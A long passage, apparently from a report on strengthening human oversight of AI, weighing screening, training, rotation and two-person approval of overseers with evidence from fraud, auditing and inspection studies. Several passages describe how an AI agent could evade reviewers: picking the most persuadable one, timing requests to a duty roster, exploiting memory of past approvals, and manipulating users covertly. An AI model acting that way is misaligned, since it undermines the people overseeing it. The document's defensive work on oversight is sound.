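Even a majority vote can depend on a minority of unreliable raters. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from the data they studied, and the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistent raters are not necessarily persuadable, so this shows only that the choice of raters can matter a good deal. Averaging also offers no protection when a single reviewer approves an agent's action.

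## Screening and training overseers

A company worried about its most persuadable evaluator can try to avoid hiring that person, or it can train its overseers to resist manipulation. The case for screening rests on several assumptions, most of them doubtful. Training is better supported by evidence, but its effects fade within months unless the company repeats it.

### The argument for screening

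A manager who wants to screen out persuadable applicants has to believe four things:

1. Certain traits make people easier to deceive.
2. The company can measure those traits in applicants.
3. The traits still matter among trained professionals.
4. The company loses less by turning such applicants away than it would by hiring them.

The claim about traits is partly true. Impulsive people fall for scams more often, and compassionate people give slightly more lenient feedback, but how trusting people are makes little difference to how well they spot lies. *Financial Fraud and Deception in Aging*, a 2023 review, lists developing reliable profiles of susceptible people as a task for future research. The best support for screening is Workman's study of employees, in which trust, commitment and obedience were strong indicators of who gave in to social engineering.

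The traits are harder to measure in applicants, who know what the employer wants to hear. The gullibility questionnaire asks people whether they are likely to fall for a scam, and hardly anyone who wanted the job would say yes. A company that relied on it would reject candid applicants and hire those who hid their weaknesses. Even candid answers may not help much, since how well people think they can detect lies is unrelated to how well they do.

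### Legal limits on testing applicants

The law also restricts what employers can measure. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act forbids employers to give applicants medical examinations, or ask them about disabilities, before making a job offer. Depression and cognitive decline, both predictors of falling victim to fraud, are medical matters. A personality test can also count as a medical examination. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled that the MMPI, a questionnaire that psychologists use to help diagnose mental illness, was one. Britain's Equality Act 2010 similarly limits questions about health before a job offer.

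Ordinary personality tests are generally legal, but an American employer may have to justify a test that rejects many more women than men, or many more people of one race than another. Women on average score higher than men on agreeableness, so a company that rejected agreeable applicants would probably reject more women than men. It would then need to show that agreeable people do the job worse, and nobody has shown this for people who oversee AI.

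### Why a weak test screens badly

Suppose a company finds a trait that correlates at 0.2 with being deceived, which is about as strong as the link between compassion and lenient feedback. The trait would account for only 4% of the variation in whether people are deceived, because that share is the square of the correlation. The rest depends on other things, such as what people know, how tired they are and how good the deception is.

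Now suppose the company finds a better test, which is right for 70% of highly susceptible people and 70% of everyone else. The company has 200 candidates, of whom 20 are highly susceptible. The test flags 14 of the 20 and misses 6. It also flags 30% of the other 180, which is 54 people, so most of the 68 people it flags are not highly susceptible.

A test with a correlation of only 0.2 would do worse. If it also flagged 68 people, it would catch nine or ten of the 20, assuming that test scores and susceptibility both follow bell curves. Picking 68 people at random would catch about seven.

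The better test reduces the share of highly susceptible people from 10% of all candidates to 4.5% of the 132 who pass. If the company hires 20 people at random from those who pass, it has a 63% chance of hiring at least one who is highly susceptible, compared with 89% if it hires from all 200 candidates. Even one can be enough if an AI agent can choose whom to ask.

A company with 200 candidates for 20 jobs has to reject 180 people anyway, so it may not mind rejecting some of them for a poor reason. But if the test results are unrelated to skill, the test will flag about seven of the 20 most skilled candidates, five of them wrongly, and the company will hire less skilled people in their place.

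### Screening for spies with the polygraph

The US government has long had a similar problem with the polygraph, a machine that records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) imagines a workforce of 10,000 that includes 10 spies, and assumes a polygraph more accurate than the evidence supports. If examiners set the threshold low enough to catch eight spies, they also accuse 1,598 loyal employees. If they set it high enough to accuse only 39 loyal employees, they catch only two spies.

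With the higher threshold, the examiners judge more than 99.5% of the workforce correctly, but they would judge 99.9% correctly if they cleared everyone without a test.

The polygraph does so badly here mainly because spies are rare. If half of the 10,000 people were guilty, as might be true in a criminal investigation, between 83% and 98% of those who failed the same test would be guilty. Screening overseers falls between these cases. If one candidate in ten is highly susceptible, the company wrongly flags about four people for each one it catches, while the examiners who catch eight spies wrongly accuse about 200 loyal employees for each spy.

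The National Research Council also warns that officials who trust the polygraph may relax other precautions. A company that had screened its overseers might likewise see less need for a second approval on risky decisions. Fear of the polygraph may deter spies or lead people to confess, even if the machine detects nothing. Screening overseers would not have this benefit, because fear of a test can't stop anyone from being easy to deceive.

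The council advised that if agencies use the polygraph at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009), Congress directed the department to revise its polygraph programme with the council's findings in mind. A 1988 law bars most private employers in the United States from using the polygraph on applicants.

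### Professional overseers and the people a company would lose

Nobody has tested whether any of these traits predicts mistakes among people who oversee AI for a living. Professionals vary less than the general public, which weakens any correlation. The National Research Council made a related objection to using the polygraph on job applicants. Examiners ask about past behaviour, such as drug use, to predict different behaviour, such as leaking secrets, and the council found no tested theory connecting the two. A company that rejected applicants because they resembled victims of lottery scams would have the same problem.

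Rejecting people who seem too kind might even backfire. The romance-scam victims in Whitty's survey scored lower than other people on kindness, and the Canadian fraud victims scored lower on conscientiousness. Compassion made people more lenient in the essay experiments, but even the least compassionate participants inflated scores more than two-thirds as much as the most compassionate did.

A company that rejected caring or conscientious applicants might also lose some of its best overseers. A conscientious tester is more likely to read the whole log. One who cares about the people a model could hurt has a reason to keep investigating after the official test ends, and to report problems even to a manager who doesn't want to hear about them. How much these qualities improve oversight is unknown, but they are close to what the job requires. There is no evidence strong enough to justify rejecting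 people for having them.

### Testing candidates with simulated manipulation

A work-sample test avoids several of these problems because candidates do part of the job instead of describing themselves. They might spend an afternoon reviewing an AI agent's requests, including some in which the agent gives a misleading reason or presses for a quick answer. The test must also include honest requests, or a candidate who refused everything would get a perfect score.

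Such a test could be far more accurate than a questionnaire. Suppose that 180 of the 200 candidates wrongly approve 2% of bad requests and the other 20 approve 30%, like the evaluators in the earlier example. The company gives everyone 20 bad requests, mixed with honest ones, and rejects anyone who approves three or more of the bad ones. The test would catch about 19 of the 20 persuadable candidates and wrongly reject one or two of the others.

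In practice the test would probably do worse, because candidates know it is a test. If being on guard cut the persuadable candidates' error rate from 30% to 10%, the company would catch only about six of them. An afternoon is also too short for candidates to become attached to a system, or to relax the way they might after months of good answers.

A company could partly solve this by continuing the tests after hiring. Many employers already send staff simulated phishing emails, and an AI company could similarly mix simulated requests into a reviewer's normal work. The company should tell staff that it runs these tests, but not when.

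These tests should record what people do as well as what they believe. In the simulated scam in Chicago, Yu and colleagues found that nearly three-quarters of those who engaged without scepticism gave away personal information, but the rest did not. An overseer who believes a false story but still follows the rule against unapproved access does much less harm than one who breaks it.

Nobody seems to have tried such a test on AI overseers. Before using it to reject applicants, a company could give it to its existing staff and see whether the results predict their mistakes at work. Even if the company never rejected anyone, the results would show what its training should cover.

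### How much warnings help

Training doesn't require a company to know in advance who is susceptible. The simplest kind is a warning. According to *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?*, Scheibe and colleagues (2014) tested warnings on 895 people whom US postal inspectors had identified as fraud victims. Volunteers phoned them, warning some about one type of scam and some about another, and asking the rest only about television. Two or four weeks later, a researcher phoned with an imitation scam, offering to help them apply for a government grant in return for a $279 fee.

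The Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* reports that people were less likely to accept a scam offer without reservation if they had been warned about either the same scam or a different one. A warning about the same scam led more people to refuse outright, but it worked only at two weeks. A warning about a different scam still worked at four weeks, though it mainly led people to accept sceptically instead of willingly. That is a limited success, because overseers with misgivings would still be approving the request.

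A warning about one scam gave some protection against another, which is encouraging because an AI need not reuse old stories. Psychologists use "inoculation" to mean exposing people to weakened versions of a misleading argument. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a review of many experiments in which this also protected people against arguments that the training had not covered. The paper argues that people who use AI need practice with its failures as well as facts about them. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from research on persuasion in general.

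*A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024) measured real behaviour and found smaller benefits. The researchers randomly assigned older victims of postal fraud to receive a letter from the postal inspectors, the letter and five further mailings, or nothing. The inspectors were intercepting mail to known swindlers, so the researchers could see who was still replying. Over four months, the single letter reduced the rate of repeat victimisation by 8.6%, and the letter with further mailings reduced it by 22.4%. The trial shows that repetition helps. It doesn't show how long the benefit lasts after the mailings stop, because they came two weeks apart and continued for much of the four months.

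### How fast the effects fade

In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) followed people for longer and also tested their response to honest offers. They randomly assigned 1,976 American adults to a three-minute video, a text with the same content, or no training. The training covered five warning signs, such as promises of enormous returns and pressure to act quickly. Participants then rated, from 1 to 10, how likely they would be to invest in two fraudulent offers and one honest one. Half of the trained participants got a reminder after three months, and everyone rated a larger set of offers after six.

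| Group | Fraudulent offers, straight after | Honest offer, straight after | Fraudulent offers, six months later | Honest offers, six months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Text only | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 4.5 to 4.8 |
| Video only | 3.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 4.5 to 4.8 |
| Training and reminder | – | – | 5.2 | 4.6 |

At first, the training cut interest in the fraudulent offers by about 40% and in the honest offer by only 7% to 12%. People had become better at telling the two apart, and slightly more suspicious in general. After six months, trained people who had received no reminder did no better than untrained people. Those who had received one were still 9.5% less interested in the frauds than the untrained group, but not significantly less interested in the honest offers. If the reminder initially worked as well as the original lesson, it lost about three-quarters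 of its effect within three months.

Even people who got the reminder preferred the frauds to the honest offers. No real money was at stake, and the first frauds showed the same signs the training described. But the reminder also worked on two frauds that participants had not seen before.

Nearly all of the reminder's benefit went to the two-thirds of participants with higher cognitive ability. Among the remaining third, those who had only read the text saw less risk of losing money to the frauds than untrained people did. Most overseers are probably in the group that benefits. But training that helps some people more than others could widen the gap between the most and least persuadable overseers, even if it made overseers harder to persuade on average.

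### Whether training makes people suspicious of everyone

The overseer's task is more like the one given to trainee professionals in a 2014 trial than like choosing an investment. In *Identifying and enhancing risk thresholds in the detection of elder financial abuse*, Harries, Yang and colleagues asked 154 students of medicine, social work and similar subjects to judge whether older people in written case descriptions were victims of financial abuse. About half the students, chosen at random, then studied an online guide to how experts weigh the evidence, and everyone judged a second set of cases.

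| Group | Abuse cases flagged, before → after | Other cases wrongly flagged, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 67% → 85% | 41% → 44% |
| Untrained | 69% → 69% | 44% → 33% |

The trained students caught more abuse, but they also made more false accusations than the untrained students, who made fewer than before. The two groups' sensitivity, measured from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgement, was almost equal afterwards, at 0.76 and 0.75. The training had mostly changed the students' response bias, which is how readily they judged something to be abuse. The researchers used experts' opinions as the correct answers, so some "false" accusations may have been right.

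The training may still be worthwhile. If 50 of 1,000 cases were abuse, the trained students would catch eight more of them than the untrained students, but would wrongly flag about 105 more of the other 950. That is about 13 extra false accusations for each extra case caught, which would be acceptable for a decision about releasing a dangerous model, but probably not for routine requests to edit a file.

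Training can also make people suspicious for no good reason. *Effective forewarning requires central route processing* (Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which some participants read a false warning, invented by the researchers, that white letters on a black background make people gullible and that swindlers exploit this. When these participants later saw a white-on-black advert for bottled water, those who read it carefully found it more manipulative than people who had not been warned did.

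Teaching people the signs of lying has also had poor results. *A comparison of the effectiveness of two types of deceit detection training* reports that older adults who learned to read facial expressions became worse at detecting lies, while an untrained group improved.

### Knowing the trick and missing it anyway

Daiku and colleagues mainly wanted to know why warnings fail, so they gave some participants sums to do while reading the advert. The false warning raised suspicion by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale among people who read attentively, but by only 0.1 among those doing sums. Nearly all of those who had read the warning could still recognise it in a list afterwards, so they had remembered it but failed to use it when it mattered.

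The same thing seems to happen in real scams. In a Japanese police survey that the researchers cite, 70.7% of scam victims knew about the method the swindler used, and 67.4% did not consider that it might be a scam. *Mental States* describes interviews with scam victims, 53% of whom saw a warning from the payment service as they paid. Some took it for a general notice or a technical fault, and some asked the scammer about it.

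A reviewer who approves requests while answering messages is much like the participants doing sums. Giving that reviewer fewer requests and more time for each might help more than another course. Training might also work better if it teaches people a specific step, such as checking the log before every approval, because they can do this without first suspecting anything.

BankSafe, a one-hour online course, teaches American bank staff to spot signs that someone is exploiting a customer, ask questions and act before the money leaves the account. In a six-month trial with 1,816 employees, those who took the course each saved customers an average of $865, compared with $70 for those who did not, and reported more than four times as many suspected cases (AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training* (2019)).

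One customer may account for more than half of the savings. Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* mentions a customer who avoided losing $500,000, while the whole trained group saved $900,915. If that total includes the $500,000, the remaining savings are about $385 per trained employee, which is between five and six times the figure for untrained staff instead of twelve times. AARP also created the course and helped to evaluate it, and its published summaries do not mention random assignment. The summaries also do not give the number of unfounded reports, so the course may have produced more false alarms.

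Even so, the result is promising because it comes from employees doing their actual jobs. The trained employees often delayed a suspicious payment or put a hold on the account, which they could do only because their employers allowed it. Training overseers to recognise manipulation will achieve little if they can't pause a request without a manager's permission.

### Tools that point out manipulation

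If people forget their training when they need it, software could remind them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested a chat window that labels manipulative messages as they arrive. It highlights the relevant words and explains how they might influence the reader and what hidden aim they may serve. The study had 488 American adults ask a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money, while the chatbot secretly tried to steer them towards a harmful belief. About half of them saw the labels.

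Labels reduced participants' average shift towards the harmful belief from 15.3 to 3.3 points on a 100-point scale, a reduction of 78% (0.5 standard deviations). With labels, participants also rated the chatbot as much less ethical and reliable, but few confronted it. They questioned its motives in fewer than 5% of their messages and showed no resistance in about 40%. The labels seem to have worked mostly by changing how people read the advice.

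This effect is larger than most training achieves, but the software used information that an overseer would lack. The chatbot planned each message in advance, including any manipulative tactic, and the software took its labels from that plan. When the researchers asked a language model to identify the tactics from the text alone, it barely agreed with human judges, and two of the researchers agreed only moderately with each other. A system trying to deceive its overseers would not label its own tactics, and a company that could read such a plan should stop the system, not just warn the reviewer.

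Smith and colleagues also didn't test the labels on an honest chatbot. Everyone in the labelled group saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, and that notice alone may have made them discount whatever it said. If so, the labels changed response bias and would have made people discount good advice too. A fair test would include honest chatbots, and some honest messages with false labels, because any real tool will make mistakes. If a tool wrongly flagged 5% of honest messages, a reviewer who read 200 honest messages a day would see ten false alarms, and might soon ignore correct warnings too. The trial lasted only one session, so it can't show how quickly that would happen.

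## Rotating and randomly assigning overseers

Rotation moves overseers to other work before a bond or a habit can do much damage. Unlike training, whose effects fade, it doesn't try to change how overseers think. Governments and accounting firms have rotated inspectors and auditors for decades, so there is a fair amount of evidence about rotation, although none of it involves AI.

### What builds up between an overseer and a system

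An overseer who stays with one system may become attached to it, and in the AISI trial attachment kept growing even as the novelty wore off. The overseer may also feel indebted for months of help, as Gene Palmer perhaps did at the New York prison. Habit is a less obvious problem, because a tester who once found a serious fault in how a model handles payments may keep checking payments and never look at how it handles passwords.

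Overseers also become invested in their past approvals. If a reviewer notices a flaw after approving an agent's changes for six months, they have to admit that some of their earlier approvals were probably wrong too. A newcomer can report the same flaw without embarrassment.

All of these can contribute to the familiarity effect, in which people become less strict after judging the same party repeatedly. Rotation limits how long this effect has to develop.

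Random assignment stops an agent from choosing its overseer, for example by picking the most persuadable of twenty evaluators. Rotation on a fixed timetable only partly prevents this, because an agent that knows the timetable can hold a request until a particular person is on duty.

### Abbink's bribery game

In 1998 the German government told its departments to rotate staff in posts that were open to corruption. Nobody could easily check whether this worked, since officials don't report the bribes they take. Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, tested rotation in a laboratory game.

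Eighteen people took part in each session, nine as firms and nine as public officials, although the instructions never mentioned bribery. They played 30 rounds in pairs, and each round went like this:

1. The firm could offer the official between 1 and 9 talers, the currency of the game. Making an offer cost the firm 2 talers, even if the official refused it.
2. If the official accepted, the firm paid the amount and the official received three times as much. There was then a 0.3% chance that both players lost everything they had earned and had to stop playing.
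3. The official made a decision. The honest option gave both players 36 talers. The harmful option gave the firm 56 and the official 30, and took 3 talers from each of the other 16 people in the room.

An official who only wanted money would take the bribe and then decide honestly, since the official kept the bribe either way and the honest decision paid 6 talers more. A firm that expected this would offer nothing. But when the same two people play repeatedly, both can profit from corruption. If the official accepts 6 talers and makes the harmful decision, both end up with 48. An official who took the bribe and decided honestly would get 54 once, but the firm would probably stop paying, and the official would then fall back to 36.

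Abbink and two colleagues had already run the game with 18 fixed pairs. Firms offered an average of 2.93 talers per round, and officials made the harmful decision in 43.3% of rounds. Abbink then ran it with 54 new people and paired them afresh at random every round. The average offer fell to 1.65 talers, and harmful decisions fell by two thirds, to 14.3% of rounds. Harmful decisions fell partly because officials received fewer offers, and partly because those who did receive one were less likely to return the favour.

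The comparison is imperfect because the two groups played at different times and Abbink did not assign people to them at random. To get more independent results, Abbink secretly divided each session into groups of three firms and three officials, so players met the same partner about one round in three but couldn't tell when. Rotation worked in this game because neither side could recognise the other. This anonymity matters for AI, and a real office usually can't arrange it.

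Later experiments found weaker effects on the firms. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries reciprocated bribes less often when rotation kept pairing them with strangers. German firms responded with fewer and smaller bribes, but the change among Chinese firms was not significant. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed to reciprocating any bribe they accepted. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions.

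Rotation reduced the officials' corruption in all three experiments, whether or not the firms stopped trying to corrupt them. This is encouraging for AI oversight, because a company has more control over its own staff than over what a misaligned system attempts. However, these officials were giving up money they could expect in later rounds. An overseer who feels grateful to a helpful system may not expect anything in return, so rotation might have less effect on them.

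### Investigators who return to the same factory

Real inspectors also do worse when they know a place well, even when nobody bribes them. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) examined seven years of Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections at American medical device plants, matching 4,767 inspections with 2,863 later recalls.

An FDA investigator's verdict on a first visit to a medical device plant was a good predictor of whether the plant would have a recall, but verdicts on repeat visits were much poorer predictors. The risk of a recall was also 21% higher after the same investigator's second inspection and 57% higher after the third, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017). The figure for third visits is less certain because there were only 171 of them.

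Recalls are a better measure than the number of violations an investigator records because, as Ball explains in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study*, a plant with fewer violations may really have improved.

Investigators do not seem to have become more lenient as they got to know a plant. In the study's appendix, investigators with more experience of a plant were not detectably more or less likely to call for official action, the most serious of three possible outcomes. The estimate is imprecise, so each extra visit could have lowered the odds by up to 18% or raised them by up to 27%. If that is right, the investigators had lost sensitivity more than they had changed their response bias. They may have been looking in the same places each time, in which case telling them to be stricter would not have helped. Siemsen suggests another explanation, that plants relaxed their standards once they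 knew the investigator.

The FDA did not assign investigators at random, so it may have sent the same person back to plants that were already in trouble. Ball and colleagues adjusted for earlier recalls and for the type of device. The pattern also held when they looked only at routine inspections and when they compared visits by the same investigator. These checks make familiarity a likely cause but don't prove it.

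The added risk came from consecutive visits. When someone else had inspected the plant in between, the returning investigator's experience was associated with a recall risk about 40% lower. Only 423 visits fit this pattern, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but the result suggests that a company could have both experience and a fresh look. An overseer could leave a system, let a colleague examine it, and then come back.

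The researchers considered two schemes, one in which investigators never inspect the same plant twice and one in which they never inspect it twice in a row. They estimated that rotation would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, and would cost the FDA $800,000 in extra travel. That is $8,000 per recall prevented, which is very cheap if the estimate is roughly right. But the FDA had not tried either scheme, and the calculation assumes that familiarity causes the extra recalls.

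Inspectors of other businesses show a similar pattern. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2014) used Florida restaurant inspection records and found that inspectors new to a restaurant reported roughly 13% to 18% more violations than inspectors on their second visit. Factory auditors in global supply chains also report fewer violations when they have audited the same factory before.

### Auditors the factory does not choose

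The FDA chose its own investigators, but in the Indian state of Gujarat, large polluting factories chose and paid the auditors for their mandatory annual environmental audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative with 473 factories over two years.

About half the factories kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

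Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a factory as within the limit when it wasn't, and the factories then polluted less.

This is the strongest evidence for changing how organisations assign overseers, because it comes from a randomised trial in real factories. But the researchers changed the assignment, the pay and the checking all at once, so the effect of random assignment alone is unknown. It would probably have achieved less without the repeat measurements, since a randomly chosen auditor can still save effort by inventing a reading.

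### Rotating the partner who signs the accounts

Rotation has its longest record and least clear results in company auditing. In the United States, the partner who leads a company's audit has to hand over to someone else after five years. The audit firm and most of the team can stay, and the company still pays the firm.

Carey and Simnett (2006), in *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality*, found that Australian audit partners who had been with a client for a long time were less likely to warn that the client might go out of business. Chen, Lin and Lin (2008), in *Audit Partner Tenure, Audit Firm Tenure, and Discretionary Accruals*, found the opposite tendency in Taiwan, where companies seemed to adjust their reported profits less the longer a partner had served them. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, found no decline in the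 quality of American audits as partners approached the five-year limit, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved it.

Rotation may have done little in the American audits because five years is already a short term, or because firms plan the handovers carefully. This form of rotation is also weak, because the new partner inherits the old team, its files and a client the firm wants to keep.

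Chinese audit data suggest that rotation can improve checking even before it happens. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that auditors corrected more of their clients' figures in both the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. The departing partners probably did not want their successors to find what they had let through. An AI company could get some of this effect by telling overseers that a colleague will recheck a random sample of their recent approvals, whether or not a rotation is planned.

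### What rotation costs

Abbink's experiment measured the benefits of rotation but not its drawbacks. He notes that people have to settle into a new job each time, employers spend more on training, and staff who can fill many posts expect higher pay. For AI overseers, the loss of expertise may be the largest drawback. A tester can need weeks to learn how a model normally behaves, and until then may not notice when an answer is unusual.

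A handover also loses information. The outgoing tester may have a suspicion too vague to write down, and the newcomer may assume that an unfinished check was complete. If the two work together for a week or so, the outgoing tester can pass on some of what would be lost, but the newcomer may also pick up their opinion of the system. Newcomers could avoid that by testing the system themselves and recording a first impression before reading their predecessor's notes.

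How often to rotate depends on how the cost of a handover compares with the cost of familiarity. Suppose each handover loses H weeks' worth of useful checking, and every further week with the same system reduces the value of an overseer's checking by a fraction k. If an overseer stays for T weeks, then

average loss per week = H ÷ T + k × T ÷ 2,

which is smallest when T = √(2H ÷ k). If a handover costs two weeks and familiarity takes away half a percentage point a week, the best stay is about 28 weeks. If familiarity does its damage four times more slowly, the best stay only doubles, to about 57 weeks. Nobody has measured k for people who oversee AI, but the square root means that a rough guess would not be far out. The formula also leaves out sudden harm, such as an approval that releases a dangerous model, which would justify a shorter stay or a second approval.

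Slow changes are harder for newcomers to see. Suppose a company updates a model every month, and each version breaks rules half a percentage point more often than the last. Over a year the rate rises from 1% to 7%, which a tester who stayed all year could notice. If four testers stayed three months each, each would see a rise of only 1.5 points and might put it down to chance. The year-long tester might not do much better, though, because people get used to gradual change. Running a fixed set of tests on every version and plotting the results on one chart is more reliable than anyone's memory and makes rotation safer.

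### When the system remembers

In Abbink's game, rotation meant that neither side had a history with the other. When a company rotates its reviewers, the new person starts with no history, but the AI system may have records of everything that happened before. An agent with long-term memory, or with access to old tickets and messages, could have information about how the team makes decisions, including which explanations it has accepted, even though the agent has never dealt with the new reviewer.

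The company can also reduce this imbalance by limiting what the agent knows about its reviewers. It can keep the records of past reviews where the agent can't read them, hide reviewers' names and start a fresh copy of the agent when a new overseer takes over. Some agents need their memory to do their work, but few need to know who approved what. Limiting what later versions of the agent know is harder, because a developer may train them on past approvals and so teach them what earlier reviewers liked.

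Wiping the system's memory can't replace reassigning the overseer, because the overseer keeps their attachment, habits and stake in past approvals.

Moving a reviewer may also achieve less than it seems to. A factory inspector who changes factories meets new managers, but a reviewer who moves from an agent that handles payments to one that handles hiring may be working with another copy of the same model, with the same writing style and the same faults. Any trust or affection would probably carry over. To change that, the company would have to assign the reviewer to a different model or to work that doesn't involve talking to one, which is difficult if all its products run on one model.

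### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Rotation became a practical question for AI companies in late 2026, when they began hosting outside evaluators in their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). OpenAI followed with shorter trials. Staff from Transluce, a research nonprofit, spend six weeks there from early December, with a fuller assessment planned for 2027 (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). A team of six from Apollo Research is staying for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

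Anthropic likened its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, a precedent that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, cites in an essay quoted by Gyges (2026) in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* The comparison also raises a problem Anthropic did not intend, because bank examiners are well known for growing too close to the banks. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to investigate what had gone wrong with its supervision. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described staff who deferred to the banks they supervised, and one employee reported seeing this set in within three weeks of starting the job. If so, even a six-week placement is long enough for the problem to begin.

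Bank supervisors have two main defences against capture by the banks they oversee. The regulator of America's national banks moves the lead examiner of a large bank after about five years, and a federal law bars senior examiners from taking a job at a bank for a year after they stop examining it. But *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, again criticised the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in June 2026 for not requiring its case managers to rotate.

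The rules for AI evaluators are less developed. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter whose five conditions include editorial control, broad access and protection against retaliation. The letter sets no limit on how long an evaluator may stay, although it describes its list as incomplete. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes "cool off periods" among its protocols, so the company has given some thought to conflicts of interest.

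Rotating individuals would help with friendships and habits, but several of the conflicts of interest belong to the organisation. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines an evaluator who gets a job offer from the company during the evaluation and worries that a critical report would mean no further invitations. A one-year bar on such jobs would deal with the offer but not the invitations, because a replacement from the same organisation would want them just as much. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Replacing one evaluator who has such ties with another who also has them would change little.

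The Gujarat trial suggests going further and taking the choice of evaluator away from the company. At present OpenAI decides which organisations to invite and approves the individual Transluce staff. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. A public body could hold the money and assign evaluators to companies at random. But few organisations can do this work, and each would need time to learn a company's systems. Evaluators would soon be sent back to companies they had already evaluated, though a gap between visits might be enough, as it seems to have been at the medical-device plants.

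Companies can also limit which employees evaluators meet. Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list, and none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages, as critics complain in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Such limits may prevent some friendships, but they also keep evaluators from learning what they have missed. Giving evaluators full access for a limited time would be a better way to get the same protection.

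There is no sign yet that METR's team has become lenient toward Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the team found most informative. But the report came out three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement, and familiarity has had little time to develop. In a longer placement, METR could replace two of the team's six members every four months. Each member would then stay for a year, four people who knew the company would always remain, and those who left could return after someone else had taken a turn.

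## Teams, second opinions and divided authority

Rotation changes which overseer judges a system, but one person's sympathies can still decide the outcome. To prevent that, a company can require two people to approve a request, let one person talk to the system while someone else decides, or send doubtful requests to an outsider before anyone answers them. Auditors call the general idea separation of duties, meaning that no one can complete a decision alone. These arrangements address different weaknesses, but adding people sometimes makes decisions worse.

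### The arithmetic of two approvals

Suppose two reviewers each wrongly approve a bad request with probability p. If their mistakes are unrelated, both approve it with probability p². Usually the mistakes have something in common, which statisticians measure with a correlation, ρ ("rho"). It is 0 when the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they always make the same ones. Then

chance that both wrongly approve = p² + ρp(1 − p).

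In the example of the twenty evaluators, the average error rate was 3.4%. Two reviewers with that rate and unrelated mistakes would both approve only 0.12% of bad requests. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.3, a reviewer would have a 32% chance of approving a bad request that the other had approved, and both would approve 1.1% of bad requests. Requiring a second approval would then remove about two-thirds of the errors instead of 97%.

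Several things can raise the correlation:

- **Shared sympathies.** Two reviewers who have both worked with an agent for months may both like it, and both give it the benefit of the doubt.
- **Shared information.** If both rely on the agent's own explanation and it leaves out the missing backup, neither will learn that there is no backup.
- **Deference.** A junior reviewer who sees that a senior colleague has approved a request may assume that the colleague checked it.

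A company can make two reviewers' judgments less correlated by choosing the second reviewer from another team, having that person start from the logs instead of the AI's explanation, and hiding the first reviewer's verdict until the second reviewer has submitted one.

Requiring a second approval also helps against an agent that can try one evaluator after another. If the agent needed two of the twenty evaluators to approve a bad request instead of one, its chance of success would fall from 52% to 13%, assuming the evaluators' mistakes are unrelated. That is still far too high for a dangerous request, so the company should also make refusals binding.

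Requiring two approvals also blocks more good requests. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 10% of good requests, the rule blocks 19% of them when the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, and 16% when the correlation between them is 0.3. That would be a small drawback for a decision to release a model but a large one for routine edits to a file.

### Partners who check less

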